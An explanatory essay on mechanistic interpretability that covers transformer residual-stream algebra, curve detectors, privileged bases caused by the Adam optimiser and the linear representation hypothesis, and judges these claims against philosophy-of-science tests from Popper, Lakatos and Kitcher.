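# General principles from mechanistic interpretability and whether they form a theory

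## Mechanistic interpretability, its general claims, and tests of a theory

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, and the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Engineers design the training procedure, but nobody writes down what the network learns, so researchers have to reverse-engineer the trained network to find out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

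Most mechanistic interpretability studies examine one behaviour, or one small part of one network, and trace the computation behind it. Researchers have drawn a few general claims from these studies about how networks store information and pass it on. Whether the claims form a theory depends partly on the evidence for them and partly on what we require of a theory.

### How a transformer works

Mechanistic interpretability mainly studies the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, as Barez, Wu and colleagues note in their long survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A transformer language model predicts how a text continues. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes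 tens of thousands in large ones. It is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps separately at each token position. The model then works through a stack of layers, each of which reads the running sums, computes something from them and adds the result back in. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given input.

Attention layers alternate with MLP layers; OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 such pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from the running sum at every position. These are short vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at that position and at each earlier one, multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results.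 It turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, uses them to take a weighted average of the values, and adds a transformed copy of that average to the current position's running sum. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions a head reads from, and the values determine what information it moves.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. If h is the running sum at a position, the layer adds W₂·ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to it. The matrix W₁ maps h to a longer vector, whose entries are the layer's neurons. ReLU leaves positive entries unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, and W₂ maps the result back to the original length. Many recent models use a different nonlinear function, but the overall structure is the same.

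After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts each running sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6. Training repeatedly nudges the weights to lower this average. The procedure doesn't specify grammar, geography or any other intermediate idea. If the weights contain such structure, it is there because it lowered the loss or was a by-product of something that did.

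### From case studies to general claims

The general claims are older than the detailed study of transformers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined individual neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 and reported that a surprising number were understandable. Their main example was a family of curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation.

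*Curve Detectors*, by Cammarata and colleagues (2020), is devoted to these neurons. For one of them, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and unrelated pictures, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired. His labels matched the neuron's activation well, but curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55 per cent of its activity when images were weighted by how strongly it fired. The team attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. When they rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and its neighbour in the family started. Simple drawn arcs raised the neurons' activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. The strongest evidence came from *Curve Circuits* (2021), which worked out a curve-detecting algorithm from the network's weights and rebuilt it in an artificial network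 with hand-set weights. The rebuilt neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did.

This work uses two basic notions, feature and circuit. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain orientation. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as line detectors and small-curve detectors that feed into a larger curve detector. These definitions are good enough to work with, though researchers disagree about how to define a feature properly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and warn against settling on one too early. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be a structure in the activations that both predicts the presence of a concept and changes the model's behaviour when someone intervenes on that structure.

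Olah and colleagues generalized from InceptionV1 to three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the basic units of networks and correspond to directions, which are fixed weighted combinations of neurons (a single neuron is the simplest case). The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They modeled these on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues offered their claims both as statements of fact and as advice on how to study networks, which makes the claims harder to judge because false statements and bad advice fail in different ways.

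InceptionV1 also has neurons that are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elsewhere, one layer has a dedicated car detector, but the next spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons, and that later layers can still tell the two signals apart because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

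The founding case study for language models is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It analyses transformers with two layers or fewer and no MLP layers, rewriting each model as a sum over paths from input tokens to output scores. A model with no layers can learn only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One attention layer adds patterns with a gap in them, where a token further back changes the odds of what follows the current one. Two layers allow induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. The picture of the residual stream as a shared channel also comes from this paper. Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had made much less progress with MLP layers, and called this a major weakness.

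More recently, researchers have hunted for features with the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Between them these lines of work have produced four claims that recur across the literature:

- Layers communicate through a residual stream, to which each of them adds its output.
- Networks represent features as directions in the space of activations.
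- Networks store more features than they have dimensions, using directions that are not quite at right angles to one another.
- Learned features split: when researchers train a larger sparse-autoencoder dictionary, several more specific entries take the place of one broad entry.

### Risky predictions

Researchers in the field have started asking how to evaluate such claims. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) proposes falsifiability, reproducibility and predictive power as standards, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) calls for shared rules for getting from results to claims. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) call for philosophers to be involved throughout. Philosophers of science already have some tests available.

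The best-known test of a theory is Karl Popper's, from the lecture *Science* (1957). As a young man in Vienna, Popper noticed that admirers of Freud and Adler found confirmation of their theories everywhere. Either theory could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who dies trying to save the child. Popper concluded that a confirmation counts only when it comes from a risky prediction, one that we would have expected to fail if we had not known the theory.

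The model case was the solar eclipse of May 1919. Einstein's theory implied that starlight grazing the sun bends by 1.75 arc seconds (an arc second is 1/3600 of a degree). The astronomers wanted to distinguish this from two rival values, which *Heads I win, tails you lose* (2015) gives as 0.87 arc seconds on Newton's theory and zero if the sun does not deflect light. Either of these results would have counted heavily against Einstein. The expedition's photographs favoured Einstein's value.

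In *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990), the psychologist Paul Meehl treated risk as a matter of degree. He argued that a theory earns credit by predicting what would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false, and that a near miss can earn credit too. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* retells his weather example. A theory that correctly predicts rain some time next April is unimpressive. One that picks out the five rainy days is more interesting, and one that also gets the millimetres right for each day deserves to be taken very seriously. The difference can be quantified with probability theory. Suppose a theory makes an observation certain. If the observation had a 90 per cent chance of occurring even if the theory were false, seeing it multiplies the odds on the theory by about 1.1. If that chance was 1 per cent, seeing it multiplies the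 odds by 100.

The curve detectors show the difference in practice. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the neuron under study were of clocks. Its response to photographs containing curves is therefore poor evidence that it detects curves, since a clock detector would respond in much the same way. A strong response to a bare arc on a plain background is better evidence, because a clock detector would not be expected to respond to it. Circuits allow an even riskier test. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

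### Unification

People want a theory to unify different phenomena as well as predict them. Newton's mechanics impressed people partly because it brought the tides, the planets and falling stones under one set of laws. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that scientific understanding consists in reducing the number of facts that we have to accept independently of one another. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in *Explanatory Unification* (1981) in terms of argument patterns, which are templates for derivations with blanks to fill in for each case. In his view, a science explains well when it derives many conclusions from few patterns.

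Kitcher later gave an example from chemistry. Helium, neon and argon form no compounds because atoms bond by sharing or transferring electrons to fill their outermost shells, and the shells of these gases are already full. The same pattern of argument, applied to other elements, yields the compounds they do form. Each of these arguments counts as an explanation because of the set of arguments it belongs to.

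One could cheat by using the template "P, therefore P", which derives every truth from a single pattern. Kitcher therefore favored stringent patterns, which restrict what may go into the blanks. The same worry applies to the claim that networks represent features as directions. If researchers will call anything a feature once they have found a direction for it, the claim fits every case without explaining any of them.

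Unification also requires more than circuit tracing. Kitcher imagines a city where, over a century, 1.04 boys are born for every girl. A full causal history of every conception and birth would be true but useless as an explanation. The ratio is explained by the general fact that natural selection favours equal numbers of each sex at reproductive age, together with the higher death rate of boys before that age. A traced circuit is a similarly detailed causal history. To unify, the general claims would have to explain why many different circuits are alike.

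### When a prediction fails

Popper's test is harder to interpret when a prediction fails. The physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out early in the twentieth century that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To derive an observation O from a theory T, they also need auxiliary assumptions A, for instance about their instruments, and conditions C that the experiment has to meet. If O fails to appear, it follows only that at least one of T, A and C is false.

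In interpretability, the auxiliary assumptions behind a test are often less certain than the hypothesis being tested. For example, if a sparse autoencoder finds no direction for a concept that the model plainly handles, the model may not represent the concept as a direction, or the autoencoder may have missed it.

Popper knew that a theory's defenders can always save it by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, but he thought this made the theory less scientific. Imre Lakatos was more forgiving. As *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) summarises his view, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members do not give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when predictions fail. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and postulated an unknown planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to its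 calculated position. Lakatos called a programme progressive when its adjustments lead to new predictions of this kind, and degenerating when they only save the theory. It can take decades to tell whether an adjustment is progressive or degenerating. Nineteenth-century astronomers also postulated a planet, which they named Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

InceptionV1's curve detectors should together cover every orientation, but Cammarata and colleagues found two large angular gaps, which they attributed in part to a separate kind of neuron that detects double curves. Someone who holds that features are directions can also keep that core claim, drop the auxiliary assumption that each curve detector is a single neuron, and look for the missing detectors spread across several neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders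 to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. By Lakatos's standard that is progress, as the discovery of Neptune was on a larger scale. Meehl would ask how likely the result was even if the theory were false. It may have been fairly likely, since a large dictionary trained on a layer full of curve detectors might well contain curves at most orientations.

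### Four kinds of claim

Some supposed general principles could not turn out to be false, so these tests don't apply to them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, clearly separates theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes, largely for this reason. A slightly different sorting works better for the claims of mechanistic interpretability.

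An architectural identity follows from algebra, so it holds for every network with a given architecture, whatever its weights. Similarly, in double-entry bookkeeping, total debits equal total credits whether a firm is thriving or bankrupt. The equality doesn't show how the business is doing, but it lets an accountant trace where the money went.

A mathematical theorem holds under stated assumptions, so it applies to a particular case only if that case meets them. The angles of a triangle on a flat surface add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has angles that add up to 270 degrees. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a flat surface. Geometry also guarantees that a space of many dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, but it cannot show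 whether a trained network uses them.

An empirical generalisation could have been false, so researchers have to test it by observation or experiment. The claim that noble gases form no compounds was a textbook example until 1962, when the chemist Neil Bartlett made a compound of xenon. Kitcher's explanation therefore concerns a regularity with exceptions. Most of researchers' claims about trained networks are empirical generalisations, and it is useful to ask how often they hold and where they fail.

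The last category includes heuristics, which guide research, and definitions, which set its terms. One heuristic in medicine is to look first for a single disease that explains all of a patient's symptoms. A patient with two diseases does not refute this rule, though doctors would abandon it if it repeatedly led them to wrong diagnoses. Definitions cannot be refuted either. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, although Pluto itself had not changed.

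A single sentence can belong to several of these categories, as the claim about the residual stream does. Each layer adds its output to a running sum as a matter of algebra. But only measurement on trained models can show whether layers communicate through that sum, because a later layer might not use what an earlier one added.

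## The residual stream: what follows from the architecture and what must be measured

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to what earlier layers produced instead of overwriting it, and a good deal of algebra follows from this addition. Elhage and colleagues collected the consequences in their 2021 paper on small transformers, noting that other researchers had already noticed many of them.

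### What follows from addition

Take one token position. Call the vector it starts with h₀, and the vectors that the layers add to it Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. After layer 1 the running sum is h₀ + Δ₁, after layer 2 it is h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂, and after the last of L layers it is

h_L = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix, such as the unembedding U, gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Each vocabulary token's score is therefore the sum of one contribution from the starting vector and one from each layer. The layers still depend on one another. Layer 2 computes Δ₂ from a sum that already contains Δ₁, so a change to layer 1 usually changes both.

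An attention layer's contribution to the stream splits further, into one term per head. The usual description stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by a single output matrix. If there are two heads, with results r₁ and r₂, the output matrix can be divided into a left block O₁ and a right block O₂, and the product is O₁r₁ + O₂r₂. Each head in effect has its own output matrix. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers use very often, has a stream of 768 dimensions and 12 heads per layer, each 64 dimensions wide, so each layer's output matrix divides into 12 blocks of 64 columns. Engineers prefer the single large multiplication because it runs faster.

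The four matrices inside a head also combine, and they matter only through two products. Let h be the running sum at the current position and h′ the one at an earlier position. The head's score for the earlier position is the dot product of W_Q·h and W_K·h′, which equals hᵀ(W_QᵀW_K)h′. If the head gives that position an attention weight of A, it adds A·(W_O·W_V)h′ to the current running sum. W_QᵀW_K, the query-key (QK) circuit, therefore determines where the head reads, and W_O·W_V, the output-value (OV) circuit, determines how it transforms what it reads there.

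Similar multiplication connects layers that are far apart. Suppose an early layer adds W_out·a to the stream, where a is a vector it computed internally, and a much later layer starts by multiplying the stream by W_in. The stream is a sum that includes W_out·a, so the later layer receives W_in·W_out·a plus terms from everything else in the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in·W_out the virtual weights between the two layers, since it acts like a direct connection. Every pair of layers has virtual weights, no matter how many layers lie between them.

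An earlier attention head's output can enter a later head's query, key or value. Elhage and colleagues call these Q-, K- and V-composition. Q- and K-composition change which positions the later head attends to. V-composition combines two movements of information into one. For example, one head can move information from the subject of a clause to its verb, and the later head can move it from the verb to another position.

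Put together, these identities allow a whole model to be rewritten as a sum over paths. The simplest interesting case has one attention layer and no MLP layers. Let E be the embedding matrix, so that E·t is the starting vector of the current token t, and let s run over the tokens that a head can read from, including t itself. Leaving aside information about position, the scores are

U·E·t + Σ A(s)·U·W_O·W_V·E·s,

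with the sum running over all heads and all tokens s. The first term is the direct path, on which the current token affects the prediction without passing through any head. Every other term is a path from one token through one head to the output.

### A two-dimensional example

In a toy example, a model with a two-dimensional stream and one attention head processes a prompt of two tokens. The tokens' starting vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). At the second position, the head gives a weight of 0.75 to the first token and 0.25 to the second. Its OV circuit is a matrix with rows (0, 2) and (4, 0), which turns (1, 0) into (0, 4) and (0, 1) into (2, 0). We want the score of one candidate for the next token, whose row in the unembedding is (2, 1).

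In an ordinary run, the head adds 0.75·(0, 4) + 0.25·(2, 0) = (0.5, 3). The running sum becomes (0, 1) + (0.5, 3) = (0.5, 4), and the candidate's score is 2·0.5 + 1·4 = 5.

The path expansion gives the same score in three pieces:

- The direct path contributes (2, 1)·(0, 1) = 1.
- The path from the first token through the head contributes 0.75 × (2, 1)·(0, 4) = 3.
- The path from the second token through the head contributes 0.25 × (2, 1)·(2, 0) = 1.

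So three of the five points came from the first token, a breakdown the ordinary calculation doesn't show. Multiplying the candidate's row by the OV circuit gives (4, 4), the virtual weights that connect an attended token's starting vector directly to this score.

The same calculation for a real one-layer model shows why a single attention head makes certain mistakes. The QK circuit relates the earlier token to the current one, and the OV circuit relates the earlier token to the predicted one, but no single head relates all three freely. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many mistakes of this kind in the weights of their models.

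The expansion soon becomes unwieldy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one head's OV circuit has 2.5 billion entries when written out token by token. An attention-only model with GPT-2 small's 12 layers of 12 heads has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, because a path can pass through any one of the heads in a layer or skip the layer. Researchers have to measure which paths matter. Elhage and colleagues did so for a two-layer model by recording its attention patterns and then rerunning it with the longer paths cut out. Paths that chained two heads by V-composition made little difference to the loss.

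### Where the expansion stops

MLP layers block the expansion because their nonlinear function doesn't distribute over sums. If one path sends 3 to a neuron and another sends −2, the neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, whereas treating the paths separately would give ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) = 3. Researchers can still split a neuron's input by path and trace where its output goes, but they can't trace an individual path through the neuron. This limitation is serious because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

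Normalisation is a milder obstacle to decomposing the computation into paths. Most transformers rescale the running sum each time a layer reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. An analyst can fold every step into the neighbouring weights except the division, because the standard deviation changes with the input. The decomposition still holds for any given input, but each path's contribution depends on the size of all the others, and paths that pass through different normalisation steps are hard to compare.

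### Why the identities risk nothing

The identities hold even for a transformer with random weights, so checking them on a trained model gives no evidence for or against any theory about that model.

One can describe an attention head as a slice of a large matrix multiplication or as an independent unit with its own OV circuit. Both descriptions are correct, but the second makes it easier to ask what the head does. For example, if an OV circuit mostly raises the scores of the same tokens that the head attends to, the head copies. Elhage and colleagues tested for copying using the OV circuit's eigenvalues, which are positive for groups of tokens that raise their own scores. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in a one-layer model 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. The OV circuit's definition follows from the architecture, but only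 measurement could show that most of these heads copy.

### What "communication channel" adds

The residual stream is partly a communication channel by construction, since a later layer in a standard transformer has no other way to receive an earlier layer's output. But calling it a channel suggests at least three further claims: that components keep their outputs separate by using different subspaces (sets of directions within the stream), that room in the stream is scarce, and that some components clear away information that later layers no longer use.

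The example above shows how separate subspaces would work. Suppose another component adds 5·(1, −2) = (5, −10) to the stream. The running sum changes from (0.5, 4) to (5.5, −6), but the candidate's score is still 2·5.5 − 6 = 5, because the added vector is at right angles to the direction the unembedding uses to compute that score. A head in GPT-2 small writes to at most 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, which leaves plenty of room for components to use separate subspaces. Whether trained heads do this has to be measured.

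*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) provides the most detailed test, using a circuit in GPT-2 small that other researchers had already traced. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, inhibition heads pass on a signal to ignore that name, and a mover head copies the remaining one.

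Merullo and colleagues first tried to find these connections with the composition score from the 2021 paper. It multiplies the matrix one head writes with by the matrix another reads with, then divides the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices. The score did not reliably distinguish heads known to interact from random ones. The team then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. This made the connections clear. In one inhibition head, a single piece composed with the mover head at a strength five standard deviations above the average of the other pieces.

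To test whether that piece mattered, the team deleted it and measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to Mary minus its attention to the first John. In most of the inhibition heads, deleting the piece cut this difference by 7 to 14 per cent, though in one head it had little effect. When the team kept only the high-scoring piece in each inhibition head, the difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept only each head's largest piece instead, it fell to 0.04, so the channel was not simply where the heads wrote most strongly.

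Replacing an inhibition head's output with a vector along the channel made the mover head avoid either the first name or the second, depending on the vector's sign and length. The channel encodes a name's position in the list, regardless of what the name is. Doing the same with random heads or other pieces had no such effect.

This is good evidence that some heads communicate through one or two dimensions of the stream. It is less clear how common such channels are. Merullo and colleagues chose heads they already knew to interact. When they examined a case of K-composition between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, no piece stood out. They did find a similar one-dimensional inhibition channel in a second model, Pythia-160m.

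*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores every possible connection in seven models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters. For components that read or write a single direction, the score is the absolute cosine similarity between the two directions. In a stream of d dimensions, the squared score would average 1/d by chance. In untrained models, 2 to 3 per cent of head pairs scored more than two standard deviations above chance, and a similar share scored that far below. In trained models, 70 to 89 per cent of pairs scored more than two standard deviations above or below chance.

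Pairs of attention heads that are less aligned than chance are the most direct evidence on whether heads use separate subspaces. In GPT-2 small, 65 per cent of pairs were less aligned for V-composition than randomly oriented heads would be, and 25 per cent were more aligned. In checkpoints from the training of two Pythia models, strong alignment appears within the first thousand steps, and below-chance alignment appears only after that. Training therefore does make some pairs less aligned. The benefit may be small, because random directions in 768 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04.

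Wang's map shows which connections the weights allow, but many of them may go unused. To test the map, Wang froze the outputs of a group of 30 heads it had linked in GPT-2 small at their average values. The model lost 94.7 per cent of its ability to predict the second copy of a repeated random sequence, compared with a median loss of 1.9 per cent for random groups of similar heads.

Wang also reports that deleting just two dimensions of the stream destroys 82 to 96 per cent of this copying ability in six models. This is weak evidence for a channel devoted to copying, because the deletion did other damage too. In GPT-2 small, the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6, which means that the typical probability of the correct token fell about fivefold. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss rose by 9.7 and the probability fell more than ten-thousandfold, so the model had lost almost all of its abilities, including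 copying.

### Scarcity and erasure

The argument that space in the residual stream is scarce starts with a count of neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a model with 50 such layers, the earlier layers contain 100 neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers contain as many again. But many neurons may be inactive or write much the same thing, so the count doesn't prove that the stream runs out of space. Elhage and colleagues also found that the token embeddings and unembeddings of large models mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free.

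*Talking Heads* describes one channel filling up. In its "laundry list" task, a prompt names 3 to 20 objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the signals from three inhibition heads, which together span a three-dimensional space, and recorded which object the mover head attended to. The space divided into wedges, one per list position. The wedges shrank as the list grew, and began to break up at around 9 or 10 objects.

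GPT-2 small's accuracy also falls as the list gets longer. Setting the three signals to suit the position of the right answer raised accuracy from 64 to 86 per cent with three objects. With eight objects, it raised accuracy to about 51 per cent, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The intervention relies on knowing the answer, so it shows that the channel helps choose the object, but not that the model could have done better unaided. The crowding occurs in 3 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so it is evidence for a limit on this channel but not for scarcity in the stream as a whole.

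The evidence for erasure is weaker. Layers can only add to the stream, so a component can remove a vector v only by adding −v. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in neurons that write in almost the opposite direction to the one they read, and in attention heads that mostly attend to the current token and write back a negative version of what they read. They called this "memory management", but cautioned that such components might delete information only under certain conditions, which could be part of some other computation.

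### A prediction that failed

Rotating every vector that enters the stream, and rotating the matrices that read from it to match, changes the coordinates but not the model's behaviour. In the example, the rotation with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns the final running sum (0.5, 4) into (−2.9, 2.8) and the candidate's row (2, 1) into (0.4, 2.2). The score is 0.4·(−2.9) + 2.2·2.8 = 5, the same as before.

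Elhage and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no set of axes that differ in kind from other directions. An MLP layer does have one, made up of its neurons, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. If the stream's axes are arbitrary, features should lie at arbitrary angles to them. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a feature would typically contribute about 1/√1280 of its length, or 3 per cent, to each coordinate, and no coordinate should stand out.

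Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 on a test batch, and found 20 to 60 outliers among the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer.

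They also wanted a measure that didn't depend on an arbitrary threshold, so they chose kurtosis. This is the average fourth power of a set of numbers' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance, and it is high when a few values are extreme. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher. It dropped to almost exactly 3 when the team applied a random rotation to the same activations, which showed that the extreme values depended on the original coordinate axes.

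Something must have made the axes different from other directions. Layer normalisation was an obvious candidate, because it subtracts an average over the coordinates and scales each one separately. The team trained a model with a version that does neither. The model performed just as well and had, if anything, slightly more extreme values.

Finite precision was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding a large number to a small one loses some of the small one's digits. A model might therefore benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. To test this, the team rotated the trained model, which no longer used standard layer normalisation. Its loss barely changed from about 3.02, so the trained model doesn't depend on its axes.

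That left the possibility that precision mattered during training. The team trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. The first used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers computed in one set of axes while the stream used another. The second used a different rotation for each read and write. Both learned as well as the original, which would be surprising if numerical precision required special axes. In both, the kurtosis of the stream was almost exactly 3. But the extreme values reappeared in the first model when the team viewed its activations in the layers' axes, whereas they almost vanished in the model with independent rotations.

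So the special axes were those of the stored weights, and the effect was large only when the layers shared those axes. This suggested that Adam, the algorithm used to train the models, was the cause. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest alternative, changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how strongly the loss depends on that weight. Adam also scales each weight's change separately. It keeps a running average m of the weight's gradient and another, v, of the gradient's square, and changes the weight in proportion to m/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant.

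Suppose two weights have gradients of 3 and 4, and the learning rate is 1. SGD changes the weights by (−3, −4). Adam corrects its running averages for having started at zero, so its first step divides each gradient by its absolute value and changes the weights by (−1, −1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), SGD moves by (−5, 0), which is the same step written in the new axes. Adam moves by (−1, 0), which is (−0.6, −0.8) in the old axes, a different step. Adam's path through the space of possible models therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored, even where the model's behaviour doesn't.

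Elhage, Lasenby and Olah tentatively identified Adam as the cause by elimination, acknowledging that they might have missed another explanation. Diego Caples and Rob Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD plus momentum, which smooths successive steps but still treats all directions alike. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) climbed above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero throughout training with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps.

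This was one small model, and SGD differs from Adam in more than its treatment of axes, but other experiments narrow down the cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, which does Adam's averaging in a rotated set of axes and effectively eliminated the outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) found that increasing ε, which makes Adam's scaling more uniform, also reduced outliers in transformers with 130 million parameters.

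### Symmetry of the function and symmetry of training

The rotation argument is still correct. Any trained transformer of this kind has infinitely many rotated versions that compute the same function. But to conclude that no axis will be special, we also have to assume that training is equally likely to arrive at any of these versions. That would be true if the initial weights favoured no direction and the optimiser's steps didn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam's steps do depend on it, so training need not have the same symmetry as the function the network computes.

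In Duhem's terms, the failed prediction rested on an identity and an auxiliary assumption about training. The identity could not be false, so the error had to be in the assumption. Lakatos would have approved of the repair, which attributed the outliers to Adam, because it implied that they should disappear under SGD, and they did.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows the difference between the two symmetries with pairs of "twin" transformers. Attention scores depend only on the product W_QᵀW_K, so rotating a head's query and key matrices together doesn't change what the model does. Singh rotated them in one twin of each pair, then trained both twins on addition modulo 47, using the same data in the same order.

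Under Adam, the rotated twins diverged at the first step, when their outputs differed roughly 10,000 times as much as those of twins separated only by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56 per cent. The rotated twins stayed as close as rounding error allowed under SGD and under a version of Adam that uses one shared scale for all the weights, so adaptive step sizes alone don't break the symmetry.

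Elhage, Lasenby and Olah regarded the privileged axes as a side effect that transformers don't need, since their rotated models trained just as well. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to make networks easier to compress, also treats the outliers as preventable. This seems right about the outliers, but Adam benefits from the ordinary axes. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) rotated the weight space in which Adam works and found that training got worse, most of all when the rotation mixed weights from different layers.

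It is also unclear whether the outlier coordinates represent anything. *From Attention to Activation* suggests they don't, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates.

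## What it means for a network to represent something linearly

Researchers usually describe features as directions, whether or not the features line up with the stream's coordinates. The claim that networks represent features this way is called the "linear representation hypothesis". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 5 papers using the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025, though the phrase doesn't have the same meaning in all of them.

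### Putting a feature in and getting it out

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. They treat a feature as a function that gives each text a number, such as how much the text is about cats, whether or not any model computes it. Let z be the list of a text's feature values and f the activation. Linear representation means that

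f = Az = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m·a_m,

where each representation vector aᵢ is a column of the matrix A and stays the same for every text. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ such that

zᵢ ≈ ⟨bᵢ, f⟩.

The brackets stand for a dot product, and the error must stay below a chosen tolerance on a chosen set of texts. Neither claim implies that features depend on the text in a simple way. Sarcasm may depend on a text's words in a very complicated way and can still be one term in the sum that makes up the activation.

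A feature's representation vector aᵢ and its probe bᵢ need not be the same vector, as Garg and colleagues show with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose that a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. A text with a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1 has the activation 2·(1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Using a_cat as the probe for "cat" gives 2.6, which is too high because "happy" contributes 0.6. The probe b_cat = (1, −0.75) gives the correct value, 2.6 − 0.6 = 2, and b_happy = (0, 1.25) correctly gives 1. Exact reading requires only that each probe have a dot product of 1 with its own feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's.

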